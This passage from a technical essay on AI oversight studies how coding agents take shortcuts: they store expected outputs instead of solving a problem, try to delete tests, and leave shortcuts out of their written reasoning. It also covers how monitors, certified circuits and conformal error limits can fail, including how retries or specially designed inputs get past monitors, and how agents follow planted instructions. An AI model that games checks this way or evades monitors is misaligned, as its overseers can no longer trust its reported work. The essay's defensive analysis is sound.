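Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, since nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in it even after this training. But an overseer also has to check the files, because finding no shortcut in the reasoning is not evidence that the agent did the work honestly.

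### An act, an intention or a route

The monitors trained on ACT labels detect whether the agent left a shortcut in its files, not whether it intended to cheat. With read-only tests, the instructions allowed the agent to print the expected outputs, so an agent that did so was not disobeying. The same monitor also caught most of the shortcuts when the instructions did not give that permission. It apparently responds to what the agent writes, whether or not the agent has permission.

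Judging whether a model took a shortcut intentionally requires other evidence. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic distinguishes a model that misses a harm from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway, because the two need different safeguards. To tell which occurred, its researchers consider what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treat the written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. If a coding agent has stored answers instead of solving the problem, a similar run might add a clear instruction that stored answers are not acceptable. The agent had probably misunderstood the task if it then solves the problem, but storing the answers again is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

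None of these monitors identifies an internal route. Two agents could write the same stored answers, one after failing to find a general solution and the other without trying, and both would receive the same label. The label also misses differences between honest programs. Competition problems and their solutions are often public, so a model may reproduce a memorised solution instead of working one out. If the program is correct, GPT-5.4 would rightly label it honest, because the files contain no shortcut. By contrast, the labels for the probes for hint-driven answers are based on what caused an answer rather than how it looks.

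An overseer deciding whether to accept a piece of code mostly needs to know what the agent did. A memorised program that sorts one list correctly will also sort the next one correctly. The overseer can test the program on new inputs, which is not possible with a bare answer such as "True". The monitor should look for attempted shortcuts, including failed ones, because an agent that tries and fails to delete a test may succeed on the next task. Intention matters afterwards, when the overseer has to decide whether to clarify the instructions or stop trusting the agent with similar work.

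How the model produced each part of a program still matters for anything the tests do not check. If the agent fills in a conversion factor or a safety limit from memory, the program will apply the value consistently whether the model recalled it or guessed it. The files contain no shortcut for a monitor to detect. The overseer has to look the value up or, if that is impossible, find out how the model arrived at it.

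## What can be guaranteed about a single answer

Ideally, an overseer who cannot check an answer would have a proof that the model reached it by a mechanism covered by earlier testing. Two methods from 2026 come with proofs about circuits, but neither proves this. Statistical methods work on ordinary language models in use and give an upper limit on an error rate.

### A circuit that matches the model throughout a region

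Ordinary faithfulness tests try a finite number of inputs, so a circuit could pass all of them and fail on an input that is only slightly different. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out with neural network verification, in which a solver tries to prove that no input in a given range can make a network break a stated condition. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The solver then has to prove that

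|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

In the main image-recognition experiments, circuit(z) and model(z) are the scores that the circuit and the model give to the correct class. The region Z contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel, and everything outside the circuit is set to a fixed value, such as zero. The proof shows that the circuit's score stays within δ of the model's on every image in Z. A second kind of proof keeps the images fixed and shows that the circuit's score stays within δ of the model's when the parts outside the circuit are set to any values they could take on images in a region.

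The networks were tiny, with 8 to 72 components (neurons or image filters). They recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or everyday objects, or helped an aircraft taxi along a runway. Each circuit covered the regions around three images. Circuits from ordinary sampling met the first condition in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network, while the certified circuits always met it. Finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. The comparison excludes the 1% to 5% of sampled circuits for which the solver ran out of time.

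The regions were also small. For handwritten digits, a certified circuit had about 16 neurons when ε was 0.01 and about 29 when ε was 0.05. The larger circuit included most of the network, so it wasn't much of a simplification.

This guarantee has the form an overseer wants because it holds for each image in the region, not just on average, but it covers only outputs. Hadad and colleagues show why this matters with a toy network that combines six parts by exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. The first part holds the input x₂, the second holds the input x₁, and the fourth is 1 if the two inputs differ. The full network outputs x₂ on every possible input, but so does the first part alone, and so do the second and fourth parts together. Proving that either of these circuits matches the network therefore gives no reason to prefer it as the account of how the network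 gets its answer.

For a deployed model, an overseer would also need a new proof for the region around each new input. Verification methods are still far from handling large language models. Even if they could, they would prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the model, but not which mechanism the model used to produce it.

### A circuit that survives changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness. Replacing a few of the examples used to find a circuit can change which components the circuit contains. Their method works with any discovery method:

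1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and repeat this 1,000 times to get 1,000 smaller datasets.
2. Run the discovery method on each of them.
3. Keep a component if it is reliably in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits. Exclude it if it is reliably absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The certified circuit contains only the components kept in the last step. The theorem states that, with a chosen level of confidence, the decision to keep or exclude a component would be the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r edits. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

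r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The main experiments on images used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r is 1. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same if any one image in the dataset were changed in any way. Larger datasets tolerate more deletion, and r reached 59 in some experiments. The method ran on standard image networks and on GPT-2 small, which are far larger than the networks that Hadad and colleagues could verify. It took only about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery method once, because most of the computation could be reused.

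The theorem applies to edited datasets, not to new inputs, and it doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit for addition and entity binding was based on 600 prompts. Replacing one of them would hardly have changed the averages, so such a circuit could well be certifiable. But if only a few examples use a mechanism, many of the smaller datasets would contain hardly any of those examples, so the mechanism's components would probably end up undecided and drop out of the circuit.

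A certified circuit can even give a different answer from the model on most inputs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so for at least 87% of the photographs the circuit was right and the model was wrong. Anani and colleagues found a separate circuit for each class of object and tested it on pictures of that class, which probably raised the circuits' accuracy. They present the result as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. That may be true, but a circuit that gets the answer right cannot explain why the model got it wrong. Anani and colleagues also warn that people could mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

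### Answering only below an error limit

Statistical guarantees don't need a description of the model's internals. In selective answering, a system gives each answer a score, shows the answers that score well enough and withholds the rest. The score could be the model's confidence or the output of a route monitor. Conformal risk control is a way to choose the threshold. Somebody labels a set of past answers as right or wrong, called the calibration set, and finds the most permissive threshold that satisfies

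(n × observed error rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled answers, α is the error limit, and an error is a wrong answer that the system would have shown. With 999 labelled answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05. The extra 1 accounts for the next answer, which is not yet labelled.

The method then guarantees that the probability of showing a wrong answer to the next question is at most 5%. This is a random-draw claim, and it also averages over the calibration sets that somebody might have collected, so an unlucky set could give a threshold that is too permissive. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version in which the limit holds for, say, 95% of possible calibration sets. This version withholds more answers and usually needs more labels.

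The mathematics would also work if an error were defined as an answer produced by a shortcut. The system would then limit how often it showed such answers, provided someone could label how each answer in the calibration set was produced.

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured over all questions or only over the answers shown. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions and shows answers to only 2,000 of them, and 500 of those answers are wrong. The error rate is 5% over all questions but 25% over the answers shown. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats controlling the total risk and controlling the risk per answer used as separate goals. An overseer looking at an answer on the screen needs the risk per answer used.

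The basic method does not control that second rate. A stricter threshold cannot increase the number of wrong answers shown, but it can increase their share if most of the answers it withholds are right. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the method can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount when a stricter threshold can make the loss worse. Other versions control the error rate among the answers shown by computing a confidence bound on it at each threshold.

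No choice of threshold can avoid withholding answers if the model is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share that a system has to withhold:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the model's error rate when it answers everything. In one task, which was to find names in text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%. Reaching 10% would mean withholding at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of its answers, even with a perfect score that withheld only wrong ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42%, the minimum was 35.6%.

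### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

All of these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on school science questions to limit errors to 10% of the answers shown. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%. A new threshold, based on answers to the new prompt, reduced it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. Moving to a different dataset is harder still. In Kotte's experiments, an unchanged threshold missed its target in 14 of 16 such moves.

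Even a change in the proportions of familiar questions can break the guarantee. Suppose a system shows 900 answers to easy questions, with 2% wrong, and 100 answers to hard ones, with 50% wrong. Then 18 + 50 = 68 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, which is below a limit of 10%. If hard questions later make up 300 of every 1,000 and the error rate for each kind stays the same, 14 + 150 = 164 answers are wrong, or 16.4%.

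Salem and colleagues set a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which made the test harsher, but the limit was still exceeded in 31% of trials when they used another model's confidence instead.

In the invented example, the average was also a poor guide for somebody with a hard question, because half of those answers were wrong even before the proportions changed. A guarantee for each individual input would solve this problem, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee of this kind is impossible without assumptions about how the data behave. Intuitively, an exact input may never have occurred before,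 so past errors are evidence about it only if it behaves like other inputs, and the data cannot establish that it does. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for conformal methods by a different argument.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes guarantees between the overall average and the individual case, for a class of groups chosen in advance. Salem and colleagues' method sets separate thresholds for groups and corrects for the number of groups, so that the limit should hold in all of them at once. In 500 trials with ordinary proportions, it never exceeded the limit for Qwen3-4B, but the model answered 48% of the questions, compared with 85% under a single threshold. Each group also needed at least 30 labelled examples.

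An overseer could therefore treat irreversible actions as a separate group with its own labels and threshold, which would improve on a single average. The overseer could not do the same for answers produced by a shortcut, because grouping them would require solving the original problem of recognising them while the model is in use.

### What the labels count as an error

The guarantee is only as good as the labels in the calibration set. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a question into a database query. Such a query is usually labelled correct if it returns the same table as a reference query, but a wrong query can pass this test. For example, if everyone in a company's Paris office joined since 2020, a query for Paris staff who joined since 2020 returns the same names as a query for all Paris staff.

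Liu and colleagues set thresholds with these labels and a limit of 10%. Two database experts then judged the answers and found that the system had shown wrong ones for 20.0% of the questions with one model and 17.2% with another. Running each query on several databases is a stricter test, but each automatic test, including this one, agreed with the experts on only 74% to 80% of the answers on which the experts agreed with each other.

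An answer that comes from a shortcut is much like a database query that returns the right table for the wrong reason. However, labels for the route a model took to an answer are less reliable than labels for queries. In the hint experiments of Angdembay and colleagues, for example, the model often did not need the hint. A threshold based on such labels would limit the rate of answers given that label, not the rate of answers that depended on the hint.

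### What a silent monitor is worth

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% come from a shortcut. A monitor catches 90% of these and mistakenly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other route | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, or 15%, come from a shortcut. A flag is therefore a reason to examine an answer, but it is far from proof that a shortcut produced it. The absence of a flag is more reliable. Shortcuts produce 1 in 100 of all answers, but only 10 of the 9,415 that the monitor passes, or about 1 in 940.

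These figures depend heavily on how common shortcuts are. If 100 of the model's answers recommend something irreversible, and 20 of those come from a shortcut, the same monitor would catch 18 of the 20 and flag 4 of the other 80. That would leave 2 shortcuts among 78 unflagged answers, or 1 in 39. This risk is about 24 times higher than the earlier figure of 1 in 940, so an overseer who quoted that figure for an irreversible action would badly underestimate the risk.

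They also depend on how the monitor performs at the threshold in use, which an AUROC does not show. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on an agent that sometimes followed malicious instructions planted in the data it read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once. This can happen if a few harmless cases score higher than every harmful one, because limiting false alarms can then require a threshold above all the harmful scores. For two related monitors, a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and treats the test as too small to be conclusive, but missing all 38 is still reason not to rely on the probe at that threshold.

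Part of the difficulty is that an agent gives a monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate p, and the checks err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 10 steps has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is about 40%. If the steps aren't independent, it could be between 5% and 50%. An overseer who has to stop a task whenever any step raises an alarm should therefore measure false alarms per task, not per step.

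A guarantee about false alarms doesn't limit misses, either. Schirmer and colleagues compared two signals for detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With a 30% limit on false alarms, a separate model trained to check each step detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solver's token probabilities detected about half.

### How many tests a miss rate needs

Suppose that researchers test a monitor on 300 shortcuts and it misses none. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1%. In general, a test without a single miss supports a bound p when

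n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 shortcuts, and a bound of 0.01% needs about 30,000. One miss among the 300 would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. To set a threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, Gao needed at least 59 independent harmless cases. One test had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit. The procedure therefore returned no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

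The test cases have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are much closer to ten cases than to 300. The cases also have to involve the kinds of shortcut that will occur in use. A monitor that catches 300 out of 300 answers driven by an expert's suggestion has a miss rate below about 1% for suggestions of that kind. This result gives no bound on the miss rate for a different shortcut, such as guessing a birthplace from a name, and more tests on suggestions would not help. This limit is the hardest to overcome, because an overseer cannot randomly sample shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

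Audits of a model's internals face the same difficulty, hence the caution from Lindsey and colleagues in March 2025 that a clean result from their methods would be only modest evidence of safety. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that an audit would find it one time in four. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

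(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

If an audit would find the mechanism 99 times in 100 when it is present, a clean result would reduce the probability that it is present to about 0.1%. The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit finds problems that are there, which researchers can estimate only by planting some. Lindsey and colleagues called the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful model is under control. They were judging the attribution graphs of that time. Better tools could change that judgement, but they would still need to be tested on planted problems.

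### Combining two monitors

If each of two monitors misses 10% of shortcuts, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the monitors' misses are independent. If both monitors miss the same shortcuts, the factor is 100%, and the second monitor catches nothing the first one missed. If we don't know how the misses are related, the joint miss rate could be anything from 0 to 10%.

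Monitors can fail together even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose half of all shortcuts are obvious, and both monitors catch all of these. The other half are subtle, and each monitor misses 20% of them, independently of the other. Each monitor then misses 10% of shortcuts overall. Both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the subtle ones, which is 2% of all shortcuts and twice the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Somebody who designs an input to get past both monitors would make the overlap larger.

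Two of Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors, both of which read activations, mostly succeeded and failed together. Pairing a detector that reads activations with a check that changes the prompt and reruns the model would be more promising, though an overseer would still have to test whether those two also fail together.

The safest approach is to treat the pair as one monitor and count the shortcuts that both miss. If there are no joint misses in 300 tests, the bound for the pair is about 1%. Multiplying the two separate 1% bounds would give 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 tests to confirm directly. This lower figure assumes that the two monitors' misses are independent, and 300 tests without a miss provide no evidence of that.

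The probabilities of escaping each check can be multiplied when answers are selected at random for the second check. Suppose an overseer randomly selects 10% of the unflagged answers for an expert to examine. The selection then cannot depend on anything the monitor got wrong. If the monitor misses a shortcut 10% of the time and the expert always recognises it, the shortcut escapes both checks with a probability of 10% × 90% = 9%, slightly less than with the monitor alone. The overseer can also use the audit to estimate how many shortcuts the monitor misses in actual use, including kinds that were absent from the tests.

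### What to do with an answer

An overseer can accept an answer, withhold it, produce it again by another method or send it to a person. If a person can check the answer, a simple rule is to send it when

P(shortcut) × P(wrong, given a shortcut) × harm > cost of checking

Suppose that, for the monitor in the table, 30% of shortcut answers are wrong, a wrong answer costs $10,000 and a check costs $5. For an unflagged answer, the left side is about 0.00106 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $3.20, so checking is not worthwhile. For a flagged answer, it is about 0.154 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $460, so checking is worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs $1 million, the figure for unflagged answers rises to about $320, and the overseer should check everything. The absence of a flag is then useful only for deciding which answers to check first. These figures are minimums because the rule counts only harm from shortcuts, and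 a sound procedure can also give wrong answers.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unflagged, and a mistake is cheap or easy to undo | Accept |
| Flagged, and nobody needs this particular answer | Withhold |
| Flagged, and another method can produce the answer | Rerun, and compare |
| Flagged, and a person can check the answer | Send to a person |
| A mistake is irreversible, flagged or not | Send to a person, or withhold if nobody can check |

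The guarantees from selective answering cover only the answers the system gives. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) leaves the withheld cases to human review or a more specialised model, and the original error limit applies to neither. These cases are also likely to be harder, so a human reviewer may make more errors on them than usual. Reviewers need something to check an answer against, such as a source, a measurement or a program to run. A reviewer who sees only the answer and the model's written reasoning may approve a guessed value because its justification is well written.

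Answering the question a second time helps if the second method cannot use the same cue. If the overseer suspects that the model relied on a hint, they can remove the hint and ask again. They can check a sum with a calculator. Running the same model on the same prompt is a much weaker check, because the model will probably take the same shortcut and give the same answer.

Repeated attempts can also defeat the monitor. Suppose that a system reruns every flagged answer until one passes, and that the model takes a shortcut every time. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each shortcut, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The answer that finally passes looks like any other unflagged answer, but the risk of 1 in 940 does not apply to it. An overseer should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep a record of the earlier flags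 with the answer, so that whoever approves it can see how many attempts were flagged.
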